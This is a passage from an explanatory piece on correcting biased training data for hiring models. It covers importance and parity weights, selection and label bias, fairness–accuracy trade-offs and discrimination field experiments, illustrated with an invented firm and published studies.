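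2. For each hire, calculate λ = φ(Zγ) / Φ(Zγ), where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ the area to its left. This is the average value of u among people hired with those features.
3. Fit a linear regression of performance on the features and λ together.

λ is about 0.35 for people who had an 80% chance of being hired and 1.75 for those who had a 10% chance, because the second group needed a much larger unrecorded advantage to get in. If λ has a clear effect on performance in the third step, that is evidence that hiring depended on unrecorded information that also predicts performance. The regression then gives the effect of the features without it.

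The method relies on assumptions that the analyst can barely test with the data. Performance must be a number that depends linearly on the features, and the unrecorded influences on hiring and on performance must follow a joint normal distribution. In practice, the analyst also needs a variable that affected hiring but has no effect on performance, such as the leniency of a randomly assigned recruiter. Without one, only the slight curve in λ distinguishes its effect from the effects of the features, and the estimates can become very unstable.

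### Neural networks and weights

Even correct weights may have no effect on a large neural network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018, published 2019) trained networks to tell pictures of cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one animal to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. The weights affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of test pictures that a network classed as dogs. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test pictures, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%). The pattern was similar for a language model that judged whether two sentences meant the same. Penalising large parameters (L2 regularization) restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, another technique against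 overfitting, did not.

Weights only affect which records a model fits poorly, and a large enough network can fit every record. No network could fit every record from the invented firm, because some people with identical résumés succeeded and others failed. Real résumés are nearly all different, so a large enough network can memorise them.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave the first formal account of the finding. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced it to the usual loss functions rather than the size of the network. Let z measure how far a record is on the correct side of the boundary between the two classes. For large z, the usual loss is close to e^(−z). A weight of 10 makes it 10e^(−z), which equals e^(−(z − 2.3)), so the weight has the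 same effect as moving the record 2.3 units closer to the boundary. As training continues, z keeps growing, and the 2.3-unit shift becomes negligible.

Their remedy is a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/z. A record with a weight of 10 then needs a z ten times as large to reach the same loss as a record with a weight of 1, however long training lasts. In tests on images, this improved accuracy by as much as 9% over the usual weighted loss. It often worked best with exaggerated weights, and in one theoretical case the best weight was close to the cube of the ordinary one. Exaggerated weights no longer make the training records resemble the target population, so an employer who used them would still need the ordinary weights to evaluate the model.

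Stopping the training early is simpler. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, the network learned to distinguish the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it learned all four at a similar pace and did well on them by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training eventually produces the same result with or without weights, although it gets there differently. Another option is to retrain only a network's last layer, which often cannot fit every record. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) examines how to choose the weights in that case.

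All these experiments involved rare and common classes in pictures or text, not job applicants. An employer can test its own network by training it with and without weights and comparing the scores. Identical scores can be correct, as they are for the invented firm's model. They are a bad sign if the network fits its training records almost perfectly but its scores don't match the success rates in weighted records held out from training.

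### Measuring fairness with correct weights

When weighting succeeds, it shows how a model treats everyone who applies. Suppose the rule is "interview everyone with a strong résumé". Among past hires, 320 of the 340 good workers from A have strong résumés, so the rule selects 94% of them. For B, it selects 80 of 95, or 84%. After weighting, the figures are 400 of 500 (80%) for A and 200 of 350 (57%) for B. Weighting widens the measured gap between the groups from about 10 percentage points to about 23.

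An employer that ignores this can do harm while trying to be fair. Suppose it wants to find the same share of good workers in each group and adjusts its rule until the shares are equal among past hires. It could interview fewer people from group A or more from group B.

| Rule | Good workers found among hires (A, B) | Good workers found among all applicants (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Interview all strong applicants | 94%, 84% | 80%, 57% |
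| Interview 89% of strong applicants from A and all from B | 84%, 84% | 72%, 57% |
| Interview all strong applicants and 63% of weak ones from B | 94%, 94% | 80%, 84% |

Both adjustments make the groups look exactly equal in the firm's records, but one actually leaves B 14 points behind and the other puts it 4 points ahead.

In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) studied the gaps that remain after such adjustments. The rule misses some share of the good people in each group, and they showed that the gap depends on how much each group's share changes between the training records and the target population. In the second row of the table, this share rises by 13 points for A and 27 for B, which accounts for the gap of 14. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the remaining unfairness always hurts the group that past decision-makers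 treated more harshly. Roughly, the errors must shift further for that group at every pair of cut-offs in the relevant range. The third row breaks this condition, so it can favour B.

A further theorem shows that if selection depended only on recorded features, weighted records give the correct rates for the target population, so the employer can equalise those rates instead. For equal selection rates, Du and Wu likewise point out that a model meeting a fairness target on the unweighted records may miss it among applicants, so the weights belong in the fairness calculation as well as in the loss.

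Kallus and Zhou tried this on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and sometimes searched people on the street. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it to target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. Then they weighted the records to match the city's population by race and police precinct, with no weight above 10. The rate stayed at 11% for white people who were not Hispanic, but rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

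These figures depend on the weighting's doubtful assumption that people the police never stopped gave officers the same reasons for suspicion, in the same proportions, as people of the same race and precinct they did stop. The model used those reasons. The study is good evidence that equal rates among people in the records can hide unequal rates among people who are not in them, but it is not good evidence of how large the differences were in New York.

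### When prejudice raises a group's scores

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that the more prejudiced an employer was against a group, the more a model trained on that employer's hires can favour the group.

The interview example shows why. The firm held B to a higher standard, so the people it hired from B were exceptional in ways the records missed, and the model credits their success to being in B. In their model, a manager hires someone from the disfavoured group only if expected performance is at least c + τ, where c is the normal standard and τ measures the prejudice. The average performance of hires with features x is then

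μ(x) + E[U | U ≥ c + τ − μ(x)],

where μ(x) is the true average for everyone in the group with those features and U is a person's unrecorded advantage. Raising τ removes the people with the smallest advantages, so the average goes up. The scores become more statistically biased, but in the group's favour. With a cut-off of 0.9, the firm's model would send forward every strong applicant from B and nobody from A.

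The result depends on what the model predicts. Some employers train models to predict whether a recruiter would hire the applicant, or count everyone they rejected as a failure. Both methods carry the prejudice over into the model. These are the scores for strong résumés in the interview example:

| What the model learns to predict | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, from hires only | 0.825 | 0.95 |
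| Being hired, from all applicants | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Performance, with rejected applicants counted as not good | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| *True chance of being good* | *0.80* | *0.80* |

Rambachan and Roth also used the stop-and-frisk data, treating officers' stated reasons as unrecorded and deleting searches to simulate different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated searches became more prejudiced against Black people, the model trained on search results placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. Models trained on the two alternative labels placed more Black people there.

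The two papers are compatible. Kallus and Zhou study what happens when someone sets cut-offs using the wrong population, and their remedy assumes that selection depended only on recorded features. Rambachan and Roth study how prejudice changes the scores, and their result requires selection on *unrecorded* features. An employer therefore can't tell which way its model is biased just from knowing that its recruiters were prejudiced.

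The reversal also has limits. Rambachan and Roth compare models trained on a prejudiced and an unprejudiced past, and do not say that either model is fair. They also assume that the performance labels are accurate. If the model cannot use group or work it out from other features, the effect can go either way. In the interview example, a weighted model that could not use group would score every strong résumé at about 0.87. According to *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022), when prejudice is below a certain level, a model that reverses it is more profitable for the firm than one that inherits it, but above that level the model that inherits it is more profitable.

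### Collecting new data

If the firm never hired certain kinds of people, or hired them for reasons it did not record, it needs new records. The most direct way to get them is to hire a few people at random from the kinds it knows least about. The firm would then know their chance of selection exactly, and interviewers' impressions would not affect who was hired. Random hiring is expensive, though. If the invented firm hired 30 weak applicants from B at random, it could expect about 24 to fail in the job, and its estimate of their success rate would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

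Interviewing an applicant costs less than hiring one, so an algorithm can select some applicants for interviews in order to learn about them. Li and colleagues tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between 2016 and 2019. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired about 10% of those it interviewed. The researchers trained two algorithms on the applications from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether the company would hire a person it interviewed, then had each algorithm select interviewees from the later applications.

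The first was an ordinary model that picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance. The second, the exploring model, added a bonus for being unlike people in its training records:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x is the applicant's features, x̄ is the average, and V measures how much each feature varied in the training data. Someone with a rare background gets a large bonus, which shrinks as the model is trained on more people like them.

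| | Recruiters | Ordinary model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewees hired (estimated for the models) | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. The company was much more likely to hire the people either model chose than those its recruiters chose, but the ordinary model cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half. When the exploring model was not given race, ethnicity or gender, the share was 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. An ordinary model with a quota to match the applicant pool did worse, with only about 10% of its choices hired. Li and colleagues think this is because the quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, whether or not that batch contained strong minority candidates.

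This was a simulation on past data, not a live trial. Nobody knows whether the company would have hired people it never interviewed, so the figures of 32% and 27% are weighted estimates that depend on the overlap and leniency checks described above. A separate test used borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. The company hired 8.5% of those whom the exploring model scored above the median and 6.3% of those below it, a difference smaller than its standard error. The label is also the company's hiring decision, not a measure of how well someone did the job.

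The simulation could not show much learning either, because the models could add a new record only when they and the real recruiters had picked the same person. Neither model visibly improved over the 16 months. To see what exploration might do with more information, Li and colleagues altered the data so that Black applicants became steadily stronger during 2018, until the company would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploring model responded quickly and soon selected almost only Black applicants. The ordinary model took much longer because it interviewed so few Black applicants that it had few records of their success.

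## Deciding which population the weights should represent

The first step in reweighting was to choose a target population, and the invented firm chose its 2,000 applicants. The later steps would have worked just as well for any other mix of the kinds of people it had hired. A statistician can check whether the weighted records match the target, but that check doesn't show whether the target was a sensible choice.

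*Optimisation Strategies for Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) acknowledges that the mathematics of its method "leaves the choice of target distribution open". It suggests using either the target that changes the data least or an existing model's training data, so that the model keeps working. These reasons are practical and have no bearing on whom the data should represent.

### Parity weights

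Some weights aim at a population that does not exist. The best-known method comes from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, who called it "reweighing". One of their examples is an employment bureau whose records show companies favouring white men for senior posts. They wanted weights that would make the outcome statistically independent of group. These *parity weights* are

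W(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y),

where a is a group, y is an outcome and P is a share of the training records. The top line is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom line is how common it actually is.

Kamiran and Calders illustrate this with ten job applicants. Four of the five men succeeded, but only two of the five women did. If sex and success were unrelated, successful women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the records. They actually make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. Successful men get 0.75, unsuccessful women 0.67, and the one unsuccessful man 2. After weighting, the success rate is 60% for both sexes.

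The invented firm can do the same once importance weights have shown how all its applicants would turn out.

| | A, good | A, not good | B, good | B, not good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 350 | 650 |
| Parity weight | 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 0.88 |
| Applicants, weighted | 425 | 575 | 425 | 575 |

Both groups now have a base rate of 42.5%, although the true rates are 50% and 35%. To train on its hires, the firm would multiply the two kinds of weight, so a good worker from B with a weak résumé would count as about 12 workers (10 × 1.21).

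Parity weights can't replace importance weights, because they keep the overall success rate and the size of each group as they are in the records. If the firm applied parity weights directly to its 675 hires, both groups would have a base rate of 64%, and A would still make up 74% of the data.

The two kinds of weight also affect the scores differently. Importance weights left the invented firm's scores at 0.8 and 0.2, which are correct. With parity weights as well, a model that can use group would give these scores:

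| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong résumé | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Weak résumé | 0.16 | 0.26 |

These scores are statistically biased estimates for the actual applicants. But every strong résumé still scores higher than every weak one, so if the firm has 750 interviews to offer, equalising the base rates in its training data does not change whom it invites. It still picks the same 500 people from A and 250 from B. A model that cannot use group membership would score strong résumés at 0.79 and weak ones at 0.21, and would also pick those 750.

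With only 500 interviews, the weights would matter. The model that uses group would choose all 250 strong applicants from B and then half of the equally strong applicants from A. Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid this. They assumed a model should ideally not use group when it makes predictions, partly because using it can lead to "reverse discrimination". They expected a model trained on balanced data would probably make more balanced predictions even without using group.

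Their own tests partly support this. On US census data, a decision tree's rate of predicting high incomes was 16.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Removing sex from the data left the gap at 16.7 points, because other features carried the same information. When they instead duplicated or deleted records near the borderline between the two outcomes, the gap fell to 3.3 points and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Parity weights gave reasonable results, but not as good as these.

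Later tests have been less encouraging. *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues, 2023) tested parity weights with five types of model on census and criminal-justice data. The weights had a clear effect mainly on decision trees, which still showed a gap in selection rates. The other models mostly changed little.

The documentation of AIF360, the open-source toolkit used in those tests, describes parity weights as a way "to ensure fairness before classification". This is true only for someone who already thinks that a fair data set has equal base rates. *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias* (2019) more carefully says that analysts choose weights to satisfy "the desired fairness metrics".

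### Are the actual applicants the right target?

Who applies depends partly on the firm. If it has a reputation for rarely hiring people from B, some capable people from B will not bother to apply. The actual applicants are therefore a less neutral choice than they may seem, even though they are real people and the firm has to choose among them.

Suppose that 250 more people from B had strong résumés but stayed away for this reason. A firm that wanted its records to represent them too would raise the weight from 2.5 to 5 for its strong hires from B, which would raise B's base rate from 35% to 44%. The firm would need outside information to know that these people existed. The new weights would leave the model's scores at 0.8 and 0.2, and they would not bring anyone in for an interview, because the firm would still have to persuade these people to apply.

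*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) describes a historical dispute over whom the data should represent. In the 1880s, major American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for only two-thirds of the benefit. They pointed to the 1870 census and other data, which showed higher death rates among Black Americans. Campaigners for equal treatment replied that records from the time of slavery could not represent people living in freedom, an objection about the target population that later data could test. They also argued that equal insurance was a matter of right even if the death rates were accurate and would not change, a claim that better data could not settle.

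The right target also depends on what the model is for. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes predicting the world as it is from supporting decisions that might bring it closer to how it should be. Someone forecasting which loans a prejudiced bank will approve needs a model that reproduces the prejudice, but the bank itself needs one that doesn't if it wants to lend fairly.

An employer that weights its training data to represent a population other than its actual applicants should at least justify that choice. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), which is about the mix of people that generative models depict, says that anyone who uses corrective weights should state what the weights are meant to achieve, which differences between people they take into account, and how far and in which direction they shift the result.

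### Fair worlds and distorted data

In *How to be fair?* (2024), Favier, Calders (a co-inventor of parity weights) and colleagues offer a way to make these assumptions explicit. They imagine a fair world that nobody can observe, and a process that distorts it into the data an analyst has. A good correction produces a model that would be accurate in the fair world. To find one, the analyst has to make assumptions about both what the fair world looks like and how the data became distorted.

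They consider two versions of the fair world:

- Under *statistical parity*, outcomes are unrelated to group, so every group has the same base rate.
- Under *We're All Equal*, people with the same features have the same chance of success whichever group they belong to. Base rates can still differ if the groups have different features.

(The second name comes from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), but other researchers use it for an assumption closer to the first.)

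The invented firm's applicants already fit We're All Equal, because a strong résumé means an 80% chance of success in both groups, but they don't fit statistical parity, because the groups' base rates are 50% and 35%. Two analysts could therefore agree on every figure and still disagree about whether anything needs correcting.

Favier and colleagues also consider two kinds of distortion. Under *label bias*, some recorded outcomes are wrong, with a probability that depends on the person's group and true outcome. Under what they call *selection bias*, the recorded outcomes are right but some people are missing, with a probability that also depends on group and outcome. This is narrower than sample selection bias in general, and the invented firm's past hiring does not fit it, because the firm chose people by group and résumé.

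Selection by outcome has a simple effect. Within each group, it multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every kind of résumé:

odds in the data = δ × odds in the fair world, where δ = P(kept | good) / P(kept | not good).

Parity weights reverse a distortion of this form. For group A, they multiply the odds by 0.85 / 1.15, or about 0.74, so a strong résumé's odds fall from 4 to 2.96 and its score falls from 0.80 to 0.75. Favier and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses parity weights is in effect assuming a particular kind of selection bias, one that left the overall success rate unchanged.

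### Why a gap can remain in a fair model

Suppose this assumption is right, so that the parity-weighted scores are exactly correct for the fair world. The average score over the firm's actual applicants is still higher for group A (45.2%) than for group B (40.3%).

The reason is that selection by outcome also changed the mix of résumés. In the fair world, 45.5% of A and 28.7% of B have strong résumés, compared with 50% and 25% among the actual applicants. Averaging the same scores over the fair world's mix gives 42.5% for both groups.

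Favier and colleagues prove that this happens whenever selection favoured successful people in one group and worked against them in the other, or affected only one group, as long as the features help predict the outcome. A firm that kept adjusting its model until the gap in its own data disappeared would therefore overshoot and make the model unfair by the firm's own standard.

Label bias does not cause this problem, because it leaves everyone's group and features unchanged. The gap measured in the data is therefore the same as the gap in the fair world. Reducing that gap to zero moves the model in the right direction, but doesn't guarantee that the right individuals get higher scores.

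### Many fair worlds fit the same data

The firm's records can't show which of these assumptions is true. Each of the following accounts would produce exactly the applicants and ratings in the example:

| What happened | Base rate before the distortion (A, B) |
|---|---|
| Nothing distorted the data | 50%, 35% |
| 300 people from B who would have done well did not apply | 50%, 50% |
| About 429 people from A who would have done badly did not apply | 35%, 35% |
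| Managers rated one in six of A's poor workers good, and one in eight of B's good workers not good | 40%, 40% |

Favier and colleagues prove that any dataset could have come from a world with equal base rates through selection bias. Correcting the scores for any such bias amounts to setting a different cut-off for each group, and nobody can tell which cut-offs are right without further information.

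Data can sometimes rule out label bias as the only explanation for a gap in success rates. In one example from Favier and colleagues, every man with a doctorate succeeded and no man with only a bachelor's degree did. Random errors in recording the men's outcomes should have produced exceptions, so the men's success rate of 71% must be about right. By a similar argument, the women's true rate could be no higher than 41%, so the two base rates cannot be equal if label bias is the only bias. At the invented firm they could be equal under label bias alone, but only if the shared rate is between 37.5% and 43.75%. These tests need almost exact success rates for every kind of applicant, which Favier and colleagues admit are hard to get in practice.

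The firm could narrow the possibilities with outside evidence, such as a survey of people who considered applying but did not, or a check of its managers' ratings against another measure of performance. But even proof that nothing had distorted the data would not settle which population the weights should represent. Someone might accept that B's true base rate is 35%, attribute it to unequal schooling, and think a fair data set should not carry those effects forward. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) points out that saying what the world ought to look like requires a philosophical concept.

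### When fairness constraints improve accuracy

The choice of target also explains a long-running disagreement over whether fairness reduces accuracy. Kamiran and Calders treated the two as a trade-off. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, objected that researchers blame biased labels for unfairness but then use the same labels to measure accuracy.

In one experiment, researchers created artificial data in which the true labels did not depend on group, then corrupted some of the labels to disadvantage one group. They trained ordinary models and models with fairness constraints on the corrupted labels. The fairer models were sometimes less accurate when measured against the corrupted labels, but they were more accurate than the ordinary model when measured against the true labels, and their advantage grew as the corruption increased. If two groups have the same base rate,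 a model that predicts different rates must be wrong about at least one of them, so bringing the predicted rates together can make it more accurate.

Wick and colleagues also used real records of criminal defendants in Florida. They treated the recorded rates of reoffending, which differed between groups, as true. Fairness constraints at first made the models less accurate, and helped only after the researchers had corrupted a large enough share of the labels.

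In a further experiment on the artificial data, Favier and colleagues added selection bias by making people with good outcomes from the disadvantaged group rarer in the training data. The ordinary model was unfair to that group. A model trained with parity weights and another that penalised gaps in selection rates both overcorrected and were unfair to the other group. A third model measured the gap on unlabelled records that selection had not distorted, and it kept the selection rates nearly equal. The researchers explain the overcorrection with their theorem, since both models were aiming for equality in distorted data. An employer could take the third approach by measuring gaps across all its applications, if it believes its applicant pool is itself undistorted.

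The evidence on parity weights is less clear than this explanation suggests. Favier and colleagues also say that in the same experiments the weights corrected selection bias and failed on label bias, as their theory predicts. That is hard to reconcile with the overshooting. In their own simulations, parity weights did worse against selection bias than the researchers expected. They had no theoretical explanation, but suspected that random forests, the type of model they used, respond weakly to weights.

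Wick and colleagues recognise that their main result can look circular, since they assumed that the truth was fair and then found that fairness brought models closer to it. They answer that this was not guaranteed, because a model that guesses at random is also fair. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but the result still depends on the equal base rates they built in, and they say their conclusions do not apply where that assumption fails. The assumption fails for the invented firm if the ratings are accurate and the target population is the actual applicants. Splitting the firm's 750 interviews equally between the groups would then replace 125 strong applicants from A with 125 weak ones from B, reducing the number of good workers interviewed from 600 to 525.

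*ABCFair* (2024) found the same pattern in a real data set on school performance, which has both biased and less biased labels for the same pupils. Enforcing fairness reduced accuracy on the biased labels and increased it on the less biased ones. The methods that seemed to offer the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the less biased ones. Employers rarely have a second set of labels to check against.

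### Searching for the best weights

An analyst can try many sets of weights and keep whichever work best, instead of deriving them from an assumption about the fair world. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with parity weights and equal weights on 11 data sets, including two from hospital patients. Its genetic algorithm started with 20 random sets of weights, then kept the more successful ones and combined and altered them over 50 generations. As with parity weights, everyone in the same group with the same outcome got the same weight.

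They defined "best" using two measures of predictive performance and two of fairness. For performance, they used accuracy or AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For fairness, they used the gap in selection rates between groups or a measure of how much groups differ in the share of positive cases the model misses. They then compared the range of trade-offs between performance and fairness that each kind of weight allowed.

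| Performance measure | Fairness measure | Data sets on which evolved weights beat both alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Selection rates | 10 of 11 |
| AUROC | Selection rates | 7 of 11 |
| AUROC | Missed positives | 5 of 11 |
| Accuracy | Missed positives | 2 of 11 |

Parity weights are meant to promote equal selection rates, but they were not reliably better than equal weights on either fairness measure.

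The comparison gave the evolved weights an advantage. Each run of the genetic algorithm tried up to 1,000 different sets of weights, while the 1,000 runs with parity weights all used the same weights and differed only in the random forest's starting point. The evolved weights were therefore bound to offer a wider range of trade-offs. Saini and colleagues also used the test data to choose the best trade-offs, which an employer choosing a model in advance could not do.

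The algorithm may have done best on selection rates because that gap is easy to narrow without helping anyone. Saini and colleagues give an example with two people in one group and four in another. A model accepts nobody from the first group and three people from the second. After reweighting, it still accepts nobody from the first group but only one person from the second. The gap in selection rates falls from 75 percentage points to 25 because two people in the second group lose their places, and the model is right about four of the six people both times.

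## Checking whether the performance labels can be trusted

Choosing the right target population does not correct errors in the ratings. Importance weights depend only on who applied and whom the firm hired, so even perfect weights can only be used to estimate how managers *would have rated* all the applicants. If managers underrate a group, a form of label bias, the estimates for that group will be too low as well.

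Suppose the invented firm's managers wrongly rate one in ten good workers from B as not good, regardless of résumé, and make no other mistakes. The 350 applicants from B whom they would rate good are then nine-tenths of those who are actually good, so the true number is 350 / 0.9, or about 389.

| Group B | Ratings are right | Managers miss one in ten good workers |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded base rate | 35% | 35% |
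| Weights (strong, weak résumés) | 2.5, 10 | 2.5, 10 |
| Model's scores (strong, weak) | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| *True base rate* | *35%* | *38.9%* |
| *True chance of being good (strong, weak)* | *0.80, 0.20* | *0.89, 0.22* |

The firm can see only the first three rows, which are identical in both cases, so no test on its records can tell the cases apart. Holding back some records for testing doesn't help, because the same managers rated those people.

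The difference would matter if the firm had only 500 interviews to offer. The model gives all 750 strong applicants the same score. If the ratings are right, any 500 of them will include about 400 good workers. If managers missed one in ten good workers from B, the firm would find about 422 by interviewing all 250 strong applicants from B first.

### What each label records

Managers' ratings are only one possible label, and each of the alternatives has its own weaknesses.

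| Label | Who has one | How it can depart from being good at the job |
|---|---|---|
| Callback for an interview | Every applicant | It records a recruiter's opinion of a résumé, including any prejudice |
| Hire | Every applicant | It adds the interviewers' opinions, and depends on how many vacancies there were and who accepted an offer |
| Supervisor's rating | People hired | It depends on the manager's standards, how much of the work the manager saw, and who got credit for shared work |
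| Retention | People hired | Good workers leave for better jobs, and people whom colleagues treat badly may leave however good they are |
| Sales | People hired to sell | They depend on the territory, the accounts a person was given, and customers' own prejudices |

Callbacks and hires avoid the selective labels problem, but a model trained on them learns to predict recruiters' decisions. The other three labels are closer to the work. Sales figures depend least on a manager's opinion, although a manager may have decided who got the best territory.

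### More unknowns than observed rates

*Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (Zhang, Ying and Miao, 2026) uses a counting argument to show why biased records cannot be corrected from those records alone. It distinguishes the decision recorded in the data from the "desert decision", the one the person deserved. The same reasoning applies to performance ratings.

With two groups and two kinds of résumé, the data provide the share of good ratings in each of four combinations. The analyst wants to know the true share of good workers in each, but managers may underrate some good workers and overrate some poor ones, and both error rates may differ across combinations. The four observed shares cannot determine all twelve unknowns, which are the four true shares and eight error rates.

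Zhang and colleagues reduce the unknowns to four with three assumptions:

- People with the same features are equally deserving on average, whichever group they belong to.
- Errors only ever hurt the disadvantaged group and help the advantaged one.
- Some feature predicts who is deserving but has no effect on how often errors occur.

For that last feature, the invented firm could use résumé strength. Let τ be the true chance of being good for a given kind of résumé, α the share of good workers from B whom managers underrate, and β the share of poor workers from A whom they overrate. Then, for each kind of résumé,

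recorded rate in B = τ(1 − α)
recorded rate in A = β + τ(1 − β).

The recorded rates are 0.8 and 0.2 in both groups, and the only solution is α = β = 0. The method would therefore estimate that the managers made no mistakes, even if they had missed one in ten good workers from B. If they had, strong applicants from B would really be better than strong applicants from A, perhaps because they had to overcome more to get the same résumé. The first assumption rules this out.

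The data would contradict the assumptions if, for example, B had a higher recorded rate than A for the same kind of résumé. But data that fit the assumptions do not prove them, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers 4,870 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. For the third assumption, Zhang and colleagues used the quality level that the experimenters had given each résumé. They estimated that 1.6% of decisions differed from the deserved one (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.4%). Most of the unfairness came from employers rejecting deserving Black applicants, especially for jobs as sales representatives. These results changed little under mild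 violations of the assumptions but could change substantially under severe ones.

### A field experiment with matched résumés

Because Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names at random, they had reason to believe that the two groups were equally good, which an employer's own files don't provide. A study of hiring models uses similar evidence from an experiment on age, reported by Neumark, Burn and Button (2015) in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* They sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security in 11 American cities. Résumés sent to the same employer showed comparable skills and experience, but the applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. Employers called back the middle group 18% less often than the youngest, and the oldest group 35% less often than the youngest.

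In *The Illusion of Fairness* (AAAI 2026), Sariola, Button and colleagues trained random forests and neural networks on these callbacks, as a firm might do to automate its recruiters' choices. They combined the two older groups. Employers had called back 2,505 of 13,401 younger applicants (19%) and 3,587 of 25,532 older ones (14%). Each model selected the 16% of test applicants with the highest scores.

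To measure fairness, they looked at people labelled as not deserving a callback and compared the share the model selected in each age group. The *false-positive gap* is the younger group's share minus the older group's. A positive gap means the model favours younger people.

They then compared two ways of correcting the data. A common resampling method randomly deletes records of older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both groups have the same callback rate. Parity weights are also meant to equalize the rates, but they keep every record.

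The second method changes the labels themselves:

1. Train a random forest to predict callbacks from the résumé and age.
2. For each applicant, predict the chance of a callback as a younger person and as an older person with the same résumé. The difference is the estimated effect of age.
3. Find the younger applicant with a callback for whom this effect is largest, and change the label to "no callback". Then change one older applicant's label from "no callback" to "callback".
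4. Repeat until both groups have the same callback rate.

Applying this to all the data at once would change about 408 labels in each group, or 2% of the total, and bring both callback rates to 15.6%. The stated aim is to correct cases where age was decisive, but the published algorithm picks the older applicants with the *smallest* estimated effect, who should be those age harmed least. This may be a mistake in the write-up.

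Without any correction, the random forest had a gap of 3.8 percentage points in favour of younger applicants. The table shows the gap after each correction, including in two variations of the experiment.

| | Resampled training data, original test labels | Resampled training data, repaired test labels | Repaired training data and test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | −3.1 | +4.2 | +1.7 |
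| Discrimination roughly doubled | −3.8 | +13.3 | +4.9 |
| Younger applicants far more likely to speak Spanish | −8 | +14.5 | Still positive |

Resampling seemed to have gone too far and produced a model that favoured older people when judged by the original labels, but the same model still favoured younger people when judged by the repaired labels. The neural network's gap was larger, at 9.5 points, which the paper's abstract reports as a "≈ 10% disparity". Training on repaired labels reduced the random forest's gap by 60% compared with resampling, but lowered its AUROC by about one percentage point.

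Sariola and colleagues explain the change of sign with a small example. Two groups each have 100 people labelled as not deserving a callback, and a model selects 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones, a gap of 10 points. Suppose another 20 younger people got callbacks only because of their age, and the model selected 15 of them. Once the labels are repaired, the model has wrongly selected 45 of 120 younger people. If 20 of the 100 older people did deserve callbacks, and the model selected 15 of those, it has wrongly selected only 5 of the remaining 80. The gap is now about 31 points, although the model's decisions are the same.

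This result depends on the repaired labels being better than the original ones. Nobody knows which of the fictitious applicants deserved a callback. The repair assumes that the two groups should have equal callback rates because the experimenters designed their résumés to match. That is a much better reason than most data sets provide, but it doesn't establish how large the correction should be or whose labels were wrong. The repair also treats the whole difference in callbacks as discrimination. Neumark and colleagues found robust evidence of discrimination against older women but considerably less against older men once they had corrected for possible biases in such experiments.

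The Spanish variation is harder to interpret. Employers preferred applicants who spoke Spanish, and the original experiment had made Spanish equally common at all ages. To imitate the selection bias in ordinary hiring data, Sariola and colleagues deleted records until 90% of younger applicants but 10% of older ones spoke it. For the neural network, resampling then produced a gap of −11 points on the original labels and +27 on the repaired ones. But the two age groups no longer had matching résumés, so it was unclear whether their callback rates should be equal. Sariola and colleagues make this point about ordinary applicant pools, but they don't describe changing the repair for this test.

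The models were also weak. Their AUROC was below 0.6 (0.5 is no better than guessing), perhaps because the experimenters had removed most of the differences that recruiters normally go by. The sizes of the gaps may therefore not carry over to real applicants. Sariola and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one data set about one kind of discrimination, that their repair may introduce new biases through the labels it changes, and that they did not compare it with reweighting.

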